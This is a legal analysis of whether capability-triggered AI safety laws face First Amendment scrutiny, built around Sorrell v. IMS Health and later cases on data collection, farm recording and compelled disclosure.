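# Do AI safety rules triggered by model capabilities regulate speech? Capability thresholds under Sorrell v. IMS Health

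## Capability triggers and free-speech review

A capability trigger is a legal condition that makes a duty or a ban apply to an artificial intelligence (AI) model because of what the model can do or say. Legislators use such conditions to regulate only the few models that could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a computer network. In the United States, these conditions may conflict with the First Amendment, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech" and binds the states as well as Congress. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health Inc.* (2011), a case about drug marketing, the Supreme Court majority treated the creation and dissemination of information as speech. A model that answers questions seems to do both. A law that applies only to models with good answers about pathogens may then count as regulating speech by subject, and courts strike down most such laws.

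### How a developer learns what a model can do

A developer makes a language model by training it on an enormous body of text. A program has the model predict the next fragment of each passage, compares the prediction with the real continuation, and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. Later rounds of training reward answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. The final numbers are the model weights, and the largest models have trillions of them. In practice the weights are a file, and anyone who has the file and suitable computers can run the model. A user types a request, and the computer combines it with the weights to produce an output, which may be prose, an image, computer code or a command for other software to carry out.

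Engineers do not write a model's abilities in one by one, and they cannot look them up in the model's file afterwards. Mark and Scher (2025) observe in *Governing AI R&D*, a study of the lawsuits that AI regulation might provoke, that even the specialists who examine the insides of models largely do not understand how they work. Developers therefore test for abilities. For weapons knowledge, testers put questions to the model and specialists grade the answers. For hacking, testers give the model some tools and a simulated network and record whether it gets in. A test that does not find an ability is weaker evidence than one that does, since better prompts or tools may draw out an ability that the first testers missed. A developer may therefore learn only late, or with little confidence, whether a capability trigger applies to its model.

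### Three sample clauses

The following clauses are invented. Each completes the same sentence: "A developer shall carry out a safety review before releasing a model that ..."

- Knowledge trigger: "... can give expert-level help in making a biological weapon."
- Action trigger: "... can break into defended networks unaided."
- Compute trigger: "... the developer trained with more than 10^26 operations."

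A knowledge trigger depends on the information a model can give a person, and an action trigger on what the model can carry out itself. A compute trigger depends only on the number of arithmetic operations, such as multiplications, used in training. The phrases are close to those in California's frontier AI law. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's explainer *California's SB 53*, the law's definitions include the figure of 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), expert-level assistance with weapons, and cyberattacks without meaningful human intervention.

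The duty is deliberately mild so that any difference in how a court treats it comes from the trigger. The developer does the review itself, needs nobody's permission afterwards and publishes nothing. Heavier duties would involve other legal doctrines. If a regulator had to approve each release, the law could be a prior restraint, which is a requirement to get official permission before speaking. Mark and Scher expect courts to allow such a scheme for AI models, largely because an approval process can give developers procedural safeguards.

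A law that required the developer to publish its findings would compel speech. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three standards that courts apply to compelled speech. Strict scrutiny is the default. For commercial speech, the *Central Hudson* test requires a substantial government interest and a rule that directly advances it without going further than necessary. *Zauderer* review is the most lenient, and most laws that require purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures survive it. It has become hard to predict which standard a judge will apply. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal applied *Central Hudson* to a California law on the disclosure of training data. He declined to block the law but warned that the AI company challenging it, xAI, had a distinct possibility of eventually winning.

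In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), a case about age checks on pornographic websites, the Supreme Court majority agreed with the dissent that a burden on fully protected speech gets the same scrutiny as a ban. Developers could cite that passage against even the modest review in the sample clauses, but only if releasing a model is fully protected speech.

### The order of a court's questions

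A judge who hears a free-speech challenge works through a fairly settled series of questions.

1. Is the regulated activity speech at all? Lawyers call this coverage. If the answer is no, the free-speech claim ends there.
2. Is the law content-based? A content-based law applies to speech because of its topic, idea or message, whether on its face (the test of *Reed v. Town of Gilbert*, a 2015 case) or in its purpose. A content-neutral law burdens speech whatever the speech is about.
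3. Does an exception apply?
4. Which level of scrutiny follows?
5. Does the law survive that scrutiny?

The Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) is a recent example of the sequence. Colorado had barred licensed counselors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counselor who uses only talk, not drugs or physical methods, challenged the law as it applied to her. Justice Gorsuch, writing for eight of the nine justices, started with coverage, which was easy to establish because her counseling is speech. He then found that Colorado regulated the content of that speech and favored one viewpoint, and that no exception applied. The Court sent the case back because the lower courts had used too weak a standard, and it did not decide whether the law could survive the right one.

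Colorado's main defense was that therapy is conduct. The Supreme Court rejected this in *Chiles*, holding that speech does not become conduct because a state calls it a treatment, even if the law mostly regulates conduct when applied to other people. NetChoice's *SCOTUS to Colorado*, a commentary from a trade group of internet companies, reads the decision as a general bar on relabeling speech as conduct, with effects far beyond counseling. An AI developer would make the same argument against a state that called a model's answers a "capability". But Chiles is a person speaking aloud, which the Court called perhaps the quintessential form of protected speech. A court would have to decide whether a model's output is comparable before the developer could rely on the Court's reasoning in *Chiles*.

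Chiles also sought relief only for her own practice. A developer that brought a facial challenge, a claim that the law is invalid in general, would have to show that the law's unconstitutional applications are substantially disproportionate to its lawful ones. That would be hard to show for an action trigger, which may apply lawfully to most of the models it covers.

There are few exceptions. The Supreme Court in *Paxton* listed obscenity, defamation, fraud, incitement and speech integral to criminal conduct as categories outside the First Amendment's protection, where the state usually needs only a rational basis for its law. *Chiles* confines a further exception, for incidental burdens on speech, to two situations. In the first, the law restricts speech because it is closely tied to separate unlawful conduct, as an offer to sell contraband is. In the second, the law restricts expressive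 conduct for reasons unrelated to its message, as when a ban on outdoor fires applies to a protester burning a flag. A state that wants a new exception must bring persuasive evidence of a long tradition of similar regulation, and the Court refused to let Colorado combine several narrower traditions to meet that requirement. A state proposing a new category of "dangerous model outputs" would need the same kind of evidence and would have very little to cite.

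### Strict scrutiny, intermediate scrutiny and the O'Brien test

Under strict scrutiny, which applies to most content-based laws, the government must prove that it has a compelling interest and that its law is the least restrictive means of serving it. According to *Paxton*, the Court has only once held that a law triggered this test on free-speech grounds and passed. In that case, *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Court upheld the federal ban on material support for foreign terrorist organizations. The speech at issue was training and expert advice, including advice on using international law to settle disputes peacefully, so the case will appeal to anyone defending a knowledge trigger. But the Court deferred to the federal executive's assessment of the facts on national security and foreign affairs, which Justice Thomas, in *Paxton*, called an unusual application of the test.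 A state legislature would have trouble claiming the same deference.

Intermediate scrutiny applies to content-neutral laws. The law must advance an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and must not burden substantially more speech than that interest requires. The state need not choose the least restrictive means, and it may address only part of the problem. In *Paxton*, the level of scrutiny affected the outcome. The trial court applied strict scrutiny and blocked the Texas law, partly because filtering software on children's devices would have restricted less speech. The Supreme Court held that the law regulated unprotected activity and burdened adults' protected speech only incidentally, so it applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law.

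The test for conduct that carries some expression comes from the Supreme Court's *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). David O'Brien publicly burned his draft registration certificate to win others over to his views against the war, and a federal court convicted him under a statute against knowingly destroying such certificates. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction. It held that a law restricting such conduct is valid if it is within the government's constitutional power, if it furthers an important or substantial interest, if that interest is unrelated to suppressing expression, and if the incidental restriction on speech is no greater than is essential to the interest. (Later cases soften the last condition into the wording about "substantially more speech" above.) The draft-card statute applied equally to a man who destroyed his card in private, and the government had administrative reasons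 for wanting the cards intact. The sample clauses differ on the third condition. A break-in harms the network's owner whether or not anyone reads what the model wrote to carry it out, but expert help with a pathogen does harm only through a person who reads and understands it, which makes it much harder to call the state's interest unrelated to expression.

### The argument against capability triggers

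Put as briefly as possible, the developers' case is this:

1. Making information is speech.
2. Training or running a model makes information.
3. A capability trigger picks out some of that information by its subject.
4. So strict scrutiny applies.

Developers need every step. A state can win by breaking any one of them, and its lawyers have something to say against each.

Defenders of capability triggers can point out that the Supreme Court in *Sorrell* did not need the claim that making information is speech, because the opinion adds that the case would come out the same way even if the data were a mere commodity. Bhagwat's *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2012), an article written soon after the decision, concludes that the Court left the question open but gave broad hints about its answer. Bhagwat found the hints extremely troubling because they put at risk a wide range of rules that protect privacy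 by controlling the disclosure of personal information. Those consequences give a court a reason to read the Supreme Court's statement narrowly, but they do not show that it is wrong, and developers can fairly reply that the Court described it as something it had already held.

The claim that training or running a model makes information is two claims, and Mark and Scher treat them separately. They think the First Amendment likely protects the algorithms that engineers write for training, since people read and discuss them, but not the weights, which are instructions to a machine. They regard outputs as likely protected, with the human user as the speaker and the model as a tool. On this view, a state can more easily defend regulating the release of weights than regulating answers. But a knowledge trigger regulates the release of weights only because of what the model would tell someone,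 so a developer will say that the answers are the true target.

The three sample clauses differ most in whether the law selects information by subject. Applying the knowledge trigger requires reading a model's answers on one topic and judging how good they are, so the developers' case is strongest there. The state can argue that the action trigger measures an event, entry into a network, and that any text produced along the way is incidental. The compute trigger mentions no subject, so a challenger would have to attack its purpose. *Sorrell* allows that argument, since under the opinion even a rule neutral on its face is unconstitutional if its purpose is to suppress speech.

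The remaining step, applying strict scrutiny, does not account for the exceptions. A state may argue that the speech is integral to crime, or it may cite Justice Kagan's concurrence in *Chiles*, joined by Justice Sotomayor. Kagan wrote that a content-based but viewpoint-neutral law would have posed a harder question, because the Court has often relaxed its standard where there is no realistic possibility that officials are suppressing ideas. The sample knowledge trigger fits that description fairly well because it applies to expert help with a biological weapon regardless of anyone's opinion of such weapons. But only two justices supported the concurrence, it concerned speech in doctors' and counselors' offices, and the majority opinion kept strict scrutiny as the general rule for content-based laws.

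If strict scrutiny applies, the state can still try to satisfy it. Preventing a biological attack is among the most compelling interests a state can have, so the dispute would be over whether the rule is narrowly tailored. A developer could offer the compute trigger as a less restrictive alternative because it doesn't single out any subject. The state would answer that a compute trigger burdens large models that can't provide useful information about pathogens and misses smaller ones that can.

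## Sorrell v. IMS Health: making information as speech

The developers' first premise, that making information is speech, comes from a dispute over drug salespeople. Pharmacies record which doctor wrote each prescription they fill. They sold those records to data miners such as IMS Health, which combined them and produced reports on individual doctors' prescribing habits. Drug manufacturers bought the reports so that their detailers, the sales representatives who visit doctors in their offices, could tailor their pitches to what each doctor already prescribed. Because the visits are expensive, manufacturers use them only for brand-name drugs, and Vermont believed that the visits drove up the cost of health care. Some doctors also considered the sale of their prescribing records an invasion of their privacy.

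### Vermont's law

In 2007 the state legislature passed a law against the practice, which is still in the state's code. As set out in the Vermont General Assembly's *Confidentiality of prescription information*, it contains three bans, and a doctor can lift them by giving consent:

- Pharmacies, health insurers and similar businesses may not sell records that identify the prescriber.
- The same businesses may not let anyone use those records to market a prescription drug.
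- Drug manufacturers and marketers may not use the information to market a prescription drug.

The statute defines "marketing" broadly to include advertising, anything meant to influence a drug's sales or market share, and measuring how well a sales force performs. But it has many exemptions. Businesses may sell or use the records for health care research, so a university researcher could buy a file that a manufacturer could not. They may also sell or use the records for reimbursement and for managing patients' care, send patients educational messages about a condition and its treatment, and give records to police officers who need them for official duties.

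The First Circuit upheld similar laws in Maine and New Hampshire. It reasoned that the data had become a commodity, like beef jerky, and that regulating its sale was regulating conduct. The Second Circuit struck down Vermont's law. It reasoned that the First Amendment protects even dry information with no advocacy or artistry, and it objected to a state favoring one side in a debate about medicines. The Supreme Court took Vermont's appeal to settle the conflict between the two appeals courts.

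### Justice Kennedy's reasoning

The Court struck the law down on June 23, 2011, by six votes to three. The Supreme Court's docket sheet, *No. 10-779* (2010), lists Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Scalia, Thomas, Alito and Sotomayor as joining Justice Kennedy's opinion. Justices Ginsburg and Kagan joined Justice Breyer's dissent.

Kennedy first found that the law disfavored marketing, which is speech with a particular content, and drug manufacturers, who are particular speakers. Researchers, journalists and insurers could all use the same records, and so could the state, which was funding its own program to tell doctors about cheaper drugs. Kennedy concluded that in practice the law went beyond content discrimination to viewpoint discrimination.

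Vermont's legislature had made this conclusion easier to reach by stating its aims in its findings. It declared that the goals of drug marketing often conflict with the goals of the state, and that the marketplace for ideas about medicines was frequently one-sided. Kennedy, citing *O'Brien*, held that a court may consider a law's stated purposes as well as its effects. He gave the hypothetical example of a government that tries to frustrate a coming demonstration by requiring two years' notice for every parade permit. Even though the rule would name no topic or speaker, its purpose would make it unconstitutional.

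Kennedy then largely avoided choosing a level of scrutiny. He wrote that a finding of content and viewpoint discrimination ordinarily all but decides a case. Vermont argued that its law burdened only commercial speech, which gets the milder *Central Hudson* test, but Kennedy concluded that the law failed under either standard.

Vermont's privacy argument failed because pharmacies could share the records with almost anyone for any purpose except marketing. Kennedy wrote that the case would have been quite different if Vermont had allowed disclosure only in a few narrow and well-justified circumstances. Vermont also argued that detailers distort doctors' decisions. Kennedy responded that detailers affect those decisions because doctors find them persuasive, and that "the fear that speech might persuade provides no lawful basis for quieting it." The state could campaign for generic drugs to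 reduce costs, but it could not pursue that goal by making the other side's arguments less effective.

### The disputed sentence

The sentence about information comes late in the opinion, in answer to one of Vermont's fallback arguments. The state had argued that selling and using data is conduct, as the First Circuit had held. Kennedy replied that the Supreme Court had already held that "the creation and dissemination of information are speech." He cited three cases, which concerned a radio broadcast of an illegally recorded telephone call (*Bartnicki v. Vopper*), the alcohol content on beer labels (*Rubin v. Coors Brewing*) and a credit report (*Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders*).

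People who quote the sentence often leave out what follows it. Kennedy then wrote only that there was a "strong argument" that the prescription data was speech. Vermont had asked for an exception to the rule that information is speech, and he wrote that the Court had no need to consider the request. The law would fall even if the data were a mere commodity, because it restricted the data based on who wanted it and what they would say with it. He compared it to a law that forbids trade magazines to buy or use ink, which would restrict what they publish even though ink is not speech.

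A court's holding is the reasoning its result depends on, and its dicta are the remarks the result could do without. Only the holding strictly binds later courts. The holding in *Sorrell* is that a state needs a good justification for restricting information based on the content of the speech it will be used for and the identity of the speaker. The general statement about information is a dictum as far as prescription data is concerned, which is why Bhagwat could speak only of hints. But when the decision came out, Berin Szoka, president of the advocacy group TechFreedom, said that the Court had "unequivocally declared" that information is speech.

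Szoka's reading goes too far, but a lower-court judge could not easily ignore the sentence, since Kennedy presented it as settled law and called it a rule. The sentence's main weakness is that the cases it cites support "dissemination" much better than "creation". In all three, somebody wanted to pass on information they already had. Only the credit agency had also compiled the information, and that case is an odd source of strong protection. The agency had wrongly told five subscribers that a building contractor was bankrupt, and the Court made it easier for the contractor to recover damages because the report was of purely private concern. Under that decision, a credit report can be speech and still get less protection than a newspaper article.

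### Incidental burdens and the dissent

Kennedy accepted that laws directed at commerce or conduct may burden speech incidentally, and he gave three examples. A ban on hiring by race may force an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign. An ordinance against outdoor fires may prevent someone from burning a flag. Antitrust law can forbid companies from agreeing to restrain trade, even though they make such agreements in words. In each example, the legislature can define the wrong without mentioning a message. Vermont's law was different because it singled out marketing, which is itself speech.

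Breyer thought the law was ordinary commercial regulation. In his view it affected expression only by depriving companies of data that could help them write better sales messages, and government rules had required pharmacies to collect that data. He saw nothing unusual in the law's focus on one subject and one industry. Electricity regulators review what power companies say about electricity, and the Food and Drug Administration oversees claims about drugs but not about furniture. If such selectivity brings heightened scrutiny, much routine regulation is open to attack. The Free Speech Center's encyclopedia entry *Sorrell v. IMS Health (2011)* records his warning that the majority was opening a Pandora's box. He would have upheld the law even under the *Central Hudson* test.

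An AI safety statute looks much like the regulation Breyer described, since it applies to one industry and covers the subjects on which that industry's products are dangerous. But Breyer was writing in dissent for three justices, so a state can't cite his opinion as law. It can still use his examples to show what a broad reading of *Sorrell* would put at risk.

### Faceprints, children's data and liquor advertising

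Litigants have since invoked *Sorrell* in disputes that have little to do with pharmacies. The AI company xAI relies on the disputed sentence in its challenge to Minnesota's law on "nudification" tools, and judges have drawn on the case when considering bans on secret recording at farms. Three other rulings concern machine-generated information, information that companies gather in bulk, or the standard that *Sorrell* requires.

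The first case is *ACLU v. Clearview AI* (2021), decided by an Illinois trial court, and its technology is the closest of the three to a language model. Clearview collects photographs of people from public sources, reportedly billions of them. According to *BIPA claims based on photographs survives motion to dismiss* (2021), a note on the ruling by the law firm Willkie, the company measures each face and compiles the measurements into searchable databases of "faceprints", which it sells to police forces and others. A faceprint is new information that software computes from existing photographs. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires companies to get a person's written consent before collecting one. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued, and Clearview argued that the First Amendment protected its work.

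Judge Pamela McLean Meyerson agreed with Clearview that the First Amendment applies to making faceprints, but she ruled for the ACLU. She wrote that making faceprints "involves expression and its predicates" (the steps that come before expression), which deserve some protection, as quoted by EFF, a digital rights group that filed a brief against Clearview's position. She applied intermediate scrutiny and found that Illinois had an important interest in privacy and security, since a person whose face data leaks has little recourse, and that the consent rule went no further than necessary. When Clearview objected that the rule would damage its business, she answered that the company had "forged ahead and blindly created billions of faceprints" without checking whether this was legal everywhere.

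An AI developer can point out that even a judge who rejected Clearview's defense thought computing new information from public material was partly a free-speech matter. But the ruling helps a state more, because the consent rule applies whatever the company means to say with a faceprint. That makes the rule closer to the consistent privacy law that Kennedy said would be a different case. A compute trigger also applies regardless of subject, but a knowledge trigger does not. The ruling has limited authority, because it only denied Clearview's motion to dismiss, and the parties settled in May 2022, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Clearview AI lawsuit (re consent over scanning of online photos, USA)*.

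In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2023), a federal trial judge in California extended *Sorrell* from selling and using records to gathering them. The state's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act limited how online companies could collect, use and share children's personal information. California defended those limits as regulation of business conduct. The judge disagreed and blocked the Act. She relied on *Sorrell* for the principle that a law regulates speech if it restricts the availability and use of information by some speakers and for some purposes, even if the information is a commodity. Her extension of *Sorrell* to gathering information matters for AI because training starts with gathering text.

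In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld the order only for a requirement that companies write reports on risks to children and for the provisions tied to that requirement. It set aside the rest of the order because the judge had not made the comparison that a facial challenge requires. The court did not settle whether collecting data is speech. *Intentionally Unintentional* (Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison, 2025) quotes Karl Manheim and Jeffrey Atik, who cite the 2023 ruling to show the danger of treating model outputs as speech. Manheim and Atik fear that AI companies could claim an unrestricted right to collect personal information because they use it to produce protected output.

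The dispute over *Sorrell*'s standard reached an appeals court in an advertising case. Five days after the decision, the law firm Gibson Dunn (2011) described the ruling as giving drug marketing the same heightened protection as core, non-commercial speech. If that were right, *Central Hudson* would no longer govern most content-based rules on advertising. Retail Digital Network, a company with video screens in a hundred California liquor stores, made a version of this argument. California forbids alcohol manufacturers and wholesalers to pay retailers for advertising, so drinks companies refused to buy time on the screens. A three-judge appeals panel accepted that *Sorrell* had raised the standard.

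Eleven Ninth Circuit judges then reheard the appeal, and all but one disagreed with the panel. In *Retail Digital Network v. Prieto* (2017), the majority read "heightened scrutiny" in the context of Kennedy's opinion. Kennedy used the phrase while answering Vermont's claim that its law regulated no speech at all, so the majority took it to mean something stricter than the very lenient review that ordinary economic laws receive. *Central Hudson* review is already stricter than that, and Kennedy used the *Central Hudson* factors to test Vermont's law. The judges added that the Second, Fourth, Sixth and Eighth Circuits had also continued to apply *Central Hudson*. Chief Judge Thomas dissented because he read *Sorrell* as requiring courts to examine a legislature's actual purpose, rather than accept justifications the government thought of later, as they had before.

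The majority's reading fits the order of Kennedy's argument better, and it binds federal trial judges in California, where a challenge to that state's AI law would probably begin. But it makes capability triggers harder to defend. On the Ninth Circuit's account, Kennedy used discrimination by content and speaker to show that Vermont was regulating speech at all. A developer could argue that a knowledge trigger likewise regulates speech because it selects models by what they can explain. The state could answer that Vermont was selective about marketing, which everyone agreed was speech, while nobody has yet established that a model's answers are speech.

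### From prescription records to AI models

Vermont's law restricted information that already existed. Pharmacies had the records, data miners had the reports, and both wanted to pass them on. Justice Kennedy relied on this when he wrote that a person's right to speak is at stake when the state restrains the use of information they possess. A capability trigger can apply before anyone has asked the model a question, when the developer has the information only as weights, if at all. A state can therefore argue that it is regulating a machine's tendency to produce information rather than the information itself.

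Developers will point to the word "creation". They can add that a law requiring a review before anyone compiles a chemistry encyclopedia would burden speech, even though none of the articles exists yet. This is a fair reply about timing, but the encyclopedia's editors want to publish their articles, while leading AI developers generally try to train their models to refuse requests for help with biological weapons. A developer that does so can hardly complain that the state is suppressing a message it wants to send. Its better complaint is that a safety review delays the whole model, and so also burdens its answers about harmless subjects such as cooking, homework and tax returns, which make up nearly all of its answers.

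*Sorrell*'s comparison with a law barring trade magazines from buying ink is probably more useful to developers than its statement that creating and disseminating information is speech. Developers could concede that model weights are a commodity and argue that the state is restricting them because of the speech they make possible. They would not need to show that weights are speech, but they would still need to show that the resulting speech is protected. In *Sorrell* a human detailer talked to a doctor, and nobody doubted that this was speech. Model weights produce outputs, and Atkinson and colleagues argue that the outputs of general-purpose models are not speech at all, because a model has no intention of communicating anything. If a court agreed, the comparison with ink would fail.

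A state's strongest support in *Sorrell* is Kennedy's account of what Vermont did wrong. Vermont feared that doctors would find an argument persuasive. Defenders of a knowledge trigger fear that a user will follow accurate instructions and kill people, whether or not the instructions persuade the user of anything. Kennedy also warned against keeping people uninformed for their own good, but a rule on pathogens mainly protects people other than the user. And the state has no competing message about biological weapons that it wants model users to hear instead. These differences make viewpoint discrimination very hard to show, but they are a weaker answer to a charge of content discrimination.

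Whether a knowledge trigger discriminates between speakers is a closer question. It can apply to every developer alike, unlike Vermont's law, which singled out pharmaceutical marketers. But it leaves textbooks, search engines and university courses alone, even where they contain some of the same facts. A developer would call this a burden on one class of speakers, repeating part of Kennedy's argument. The state would reply, as Breyer did in part, that it is regulating a product, one that can answer follow-up questions from a novice whose experiment has gone wrong, which a textbook can't. A judge who sees AI developers as publishers will find the selectivity suspicious, while one who sees them as manufacturers will find it normal, because a regulator of one kind of product usually leaves others alone.

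Kennedy's examples of incidental burdens separate action triggers from knowledge triggers more clearly. An action trigger fits the allowance for such burdens well, since breaking into a network is a wrong of the same kind as lighting an outdoor fire. For a knowledge trigger, the state's best analogy is the antitrust example, since companies can break antitrust law using only words. But those words commit the companies to fixing a price or dividing a market, whereas a model's explanation of a laboratory technique doesn't commit anyone to do anything.

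A compute trigger is open to the same kind of attack as Kennedy's parade rule, so the legislature's findings could decide the case. If the legislature finds that very large models may cause physical harm in ways that are hard to predict, a challenger would have little support for that attack. Findings that models spread one-sided opinions would put the statute at much greater risk, because it would then resemble Vermont's. Findings about instructions for making weapons fall in between. They would show that the legislature was thinking about content, but Kennedy was concerned with governments that act out of disagreement with a message.

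Kennedy never said in *Sorrell* that Vermont's law had to meet strict scrutiny, so developers must rely on other cases for that last step of their argument. Nor can a state simply claim the more lenient test that the Ninth Circuit preserved in *Prieto*. That test applies to commercial speech, which the narrow definition quoted by the Ninth Circuit limits to speech that does no more than propose a commercial transaction. A developer's advertisement for its model fits that definition, but the model's answer to a question about a virus does not, even if the user pays for it, because selling speech does not make it commercial. For such answers, the level of scrutiny would depend on whether the court considers the law content-based, and in *Reed*, four years after *Sorrell*, the Supreme Court made that easier to establish from a law's text alone.

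## Farm-recording and data-collection laws

The cases that Justice Kennedy cited in *Sorrell* gave little support to the idea that creating information is speech. Federal appeals courts have since given that idea more support in disputes about water samples, hidden cameras in barns and recordings of police officers. Several now treat making a record as a protected step toward publishing it. Laws have often survived despite this protection, especially those that limit how or where people record but not what they record.

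### Wyoming's law on data about land

Western Watersheds Project, an environmental group, reports on water quality to Wyoming's environmental agency. In 2015, while the group was fighting a lawsuit that accused its Wyoming director of trespassing to gather such data, the state legislature passed a criminal and a civil statute against collecting it. Western Watersheds Project's *Wyoming’s Data Trespass Laws Overturned Once and For All!* (2018) describes the group as their clear target. The original statutes covered only data meant for a government agency, and they ordered agencies to delete and ignore any unlawfully collected data.

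After a judge let the free-speech claims go ahead, Wyoming rewrote the statutes in 2016. The Tenth Circuit's *Western Watersheds Project v. Michael* (2017) concerned one part of the new version, which applied to a person who did three things:

1. crossed private land without permission to reach adjacent or nearby land;
2. collected "resource data" there, meaning any data about land or land use, including air, water, soil and animals;
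3. recorded the location.

Collecting included taking a water sample, photographing an animal and writing notes about a habitat. The maximum penalty was a year in prison and a $1,000 fine, compared with six months and $750 for ordinary trespass. Unlike ordinary trespass, the new offense did not require the person to know that they had no permission. A hiker who strayed over an unmarked boundary, then later photographed wildlife on public land and noted the coordinates, could have faced the higher penalty.

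Wyoming argued that nobody has a free-speech right to trespass, and the trial judge dismissed the case. The Tenth Circuit reversed. Judge Lucero wrote that the statutes raised the penalty for trespass only if the trespasser went on to collect data on public land, so the court had to decide whether collecting the data was speech. He quoted Kennedy's sentence in Sorrell that creating and disseminating information is speech, and applied it as a rule. He reasoned that if the First Amendment did not protect the creation of speech, a government could get around the amendment by stopping speech at its source. Photographing animals or taking notes on a habitat was therefore protected in the same way as filming the police. Lucero admitted that taking a water sample was further from pure speech, but he held that it was protected too, because the statutes applied only to people who also recorded the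 location, which the groups needed for their advocacy.

Lucero also thought that *Zemel v. Rusk* (1965) might have controlled a challenge to Wyoming's ordinary trespass law. In *Zemel*, the Supreme Court rejected a traveler's claim that a ban on visiting Cuba violated the First Amendment by keeping information from citizens. Almost any restriction on action reduces somebody's access to information, and the Court refused to treat all such restrictions as limits on speech. The travel ban would have resembled the data statutes only if it had forbidden people to go to Cuba to write about it or film it.

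The case went back to the trial judge to decide whether the provisions survived scrutiny. In October 2018, in *Western Watersheds Project et al v. Attorney General et al*, Judge Skavdahl found them clearly content-based because officials had to examine what a person had collected to know whether the provisions applied. Wyoming had argued that they covered all land data, whatever the data showed. Skavdahl answered that this made them only viewpoint-neutral, which did not exempt them from strict scrutiny.

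The provisions failed that test. The state said it was protecting property rights, but landowners testified that hunters, campers, climbers and others gave them as much trouble or more. One landowner was content with the law because only the data collectors were "out to damage my reputation." Wyoming could also have toughened its ordinary trespass law or enforced it better. Skavdahl permanently blocked the provisions about crossing private land. The groups' appeal had not covered the separate bans on collecting data on private land itself.

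### Recording police officers and farms

Lucero drew on *ACLU v. Alvarez* (2012), a Seventh Circuit case about an Illinois law that made it a crime to audio-record a conversation without everyone's consent. The law covered the ACLU's plan to record police officers openly while they worked in public. The court held that the right to publish a recording would be insecure if the state could freely punish people for making one. It thought the law would probably fail even intermediate scrutiny as applied to the ACLU's plan, so it did not need to find the law content-based. It ordered the trial court to block the law's use against the ACLU.

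Critics call laws against undercover investigations on farms "ag-gag" laws. Idaho passed one in 2014, after an activist took a job at a dairy and secretly filmed workers beating cows and dragging one by a chain around her neck. The state's dairy trade association drafted the bill. Some legislators spoke of farm security and privacy, but one supporter called animal-rights groups terrorists, and another legislator doubted that the bill would have existed without the video.

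In *Animal Legal Defense Fund v. Wasden* (2018), the Ninth Circuit reviewed four parts of the law, including one that made it a crime to enter a farm facility closed to the public and record its "operations" without the owner's consent. Judge McKeown wrote that separating the making of a video from the video itself would defy common sense, and that recording is expressive because the person filming chooses the content, composition, lighting and angles. The ban was content-based on its face because it applied only to some subjects and officials had to watch a recording to know whether it was illegal. At a vineyard, for example, someone could have filmed the art collection but not the winemaking.

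The recording ban failed strict scrutiny. Idaho could not explain why it covered video but not photographs, or why filming a farm's operations threatened privacy more than filming an employee's birthday party. Farmers could already sue over stolen trade secrets and invasions of privacy. All three judges agreed that the recording ban was invalid. The court upheld the law's bans on obtaining a farm's records by lying and on lying to get a job with intent to injure the business. It struck down the ban on lying merely to enter a farm, over a partial dissent by Judge Bea, who considered such an entry an ordinary trespass.

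North Carolina's Property Protection Act did not name farms, but let any property owner sue a person who exceeded their permission to be in a nonpublic area. According to the University of Georgia First Amendment Clinic, the disputed provisions included taking notes or photographs and using them against the owner's interest, making recordings and using them in the same way, and leaving a camera running unattended. In *PETA v. North Carolina Farm Bureau* (2023), the Fourth Circuit held four provisions invalid as applied to newsgathering by animal-rights groups. It did not need to decide whether they were content-based, because it found that they failed even intermediate scrutiny. In a passage quoted by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, Judge Floyd wrote that an employer may turn away a journalist who wants to film in secret, but this does not mean that a state may create new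 categories of unprotected speech to punish that journalist.

Judge Rushing dissented. According to the ABA Journal, she considered the Act a generally applicable law that could be enforced equally against a reporter and a business competitor, and she relied on an earlier Fourth Circuit case about journalists who took jobs at Food Lion supermarkets and filmed there. A jury had awarded Food Lion $5.5 million, which the courts reduced to $2. A developer challenging a broadly worded AI law would face the same kind of argument, that a law covering a whole industry does not regulate speech just because some of the people it covers produce information.

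### Iowa's cameras and Oregon's conversations

The first of Iowa's several farm-recording laws banned lying to enter a farm facility and lying on a job application. In 2021 the Eighth Circuit upheld the ban on lying to enter, in effect disagreeing with the Ninth Circuit's decision on Idaho's law. The Eighth Circuit struck down the job application rule because, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Animal Legal Defense Fund v. Reynolds* (2024), it covered false statements that didn't affect hiring decisions. In January 2024 the court upheld a later version of the law.

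The Eighth Circuit decided a second case the same day, also called *Animal Legal Defense Fund v. Reynolds* (2024), about a 2021 law against using a camera while trespassing. A first offense carries up to two years in prison, compared with thirty days for simple trespass. The court assumed, without deciding, that the recording was protected. It applied intermediate scrutiny because the law covers a trespasser's camera regardless of what it records, and it found that recording worsens the harm to the owner's property and privacy.

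This result is hard to reconcile completely with Skavdahl's decision. Both states increased the penalty for trespass when the trespasser gathered information. Skavdahl faulted Wyoming for not strengthening its ordinary trespass law instead, while the Eighth Circuit held that Iowa did not have to do that because its concern was trespass with a camera. The different levels of scrutiny explain most of the conflict between the rulings. Wyoming had to show that no less restrictive law would work because it had singled out data about land, and Iowa did not have to show this. Iowa's ban also applied only while the trespasser was on the property, whereas Wyoming punished people for what they recorded after leaving it.

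Two of the groups then challenged Iowa's law as it applied to them. In *People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals v. Reynolds* (2025), Chief Judge Rose of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Iowa held that recording during a trespass is protected because it is part of the process of informing the public. She still upheld the law, which left the groups free to film from public land, interview employees or ask for permission, and did not forbid anyone to publish a recording. On April 23, 2026, the Eighth Circuit affirmed her decision but declined to endorse her view that the First Amendment protects trespassers' recordings. Bloomberg Law's *Iowa Advocacy Group’s ‘Ag-Gag’ Law Challenge Rejected on Appeal* (2026) reports that the judges called that an open question. The court held that the law was narrowly tailored, despite the protesters' argument that owners had told them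 to leave but never told them to stop filming.

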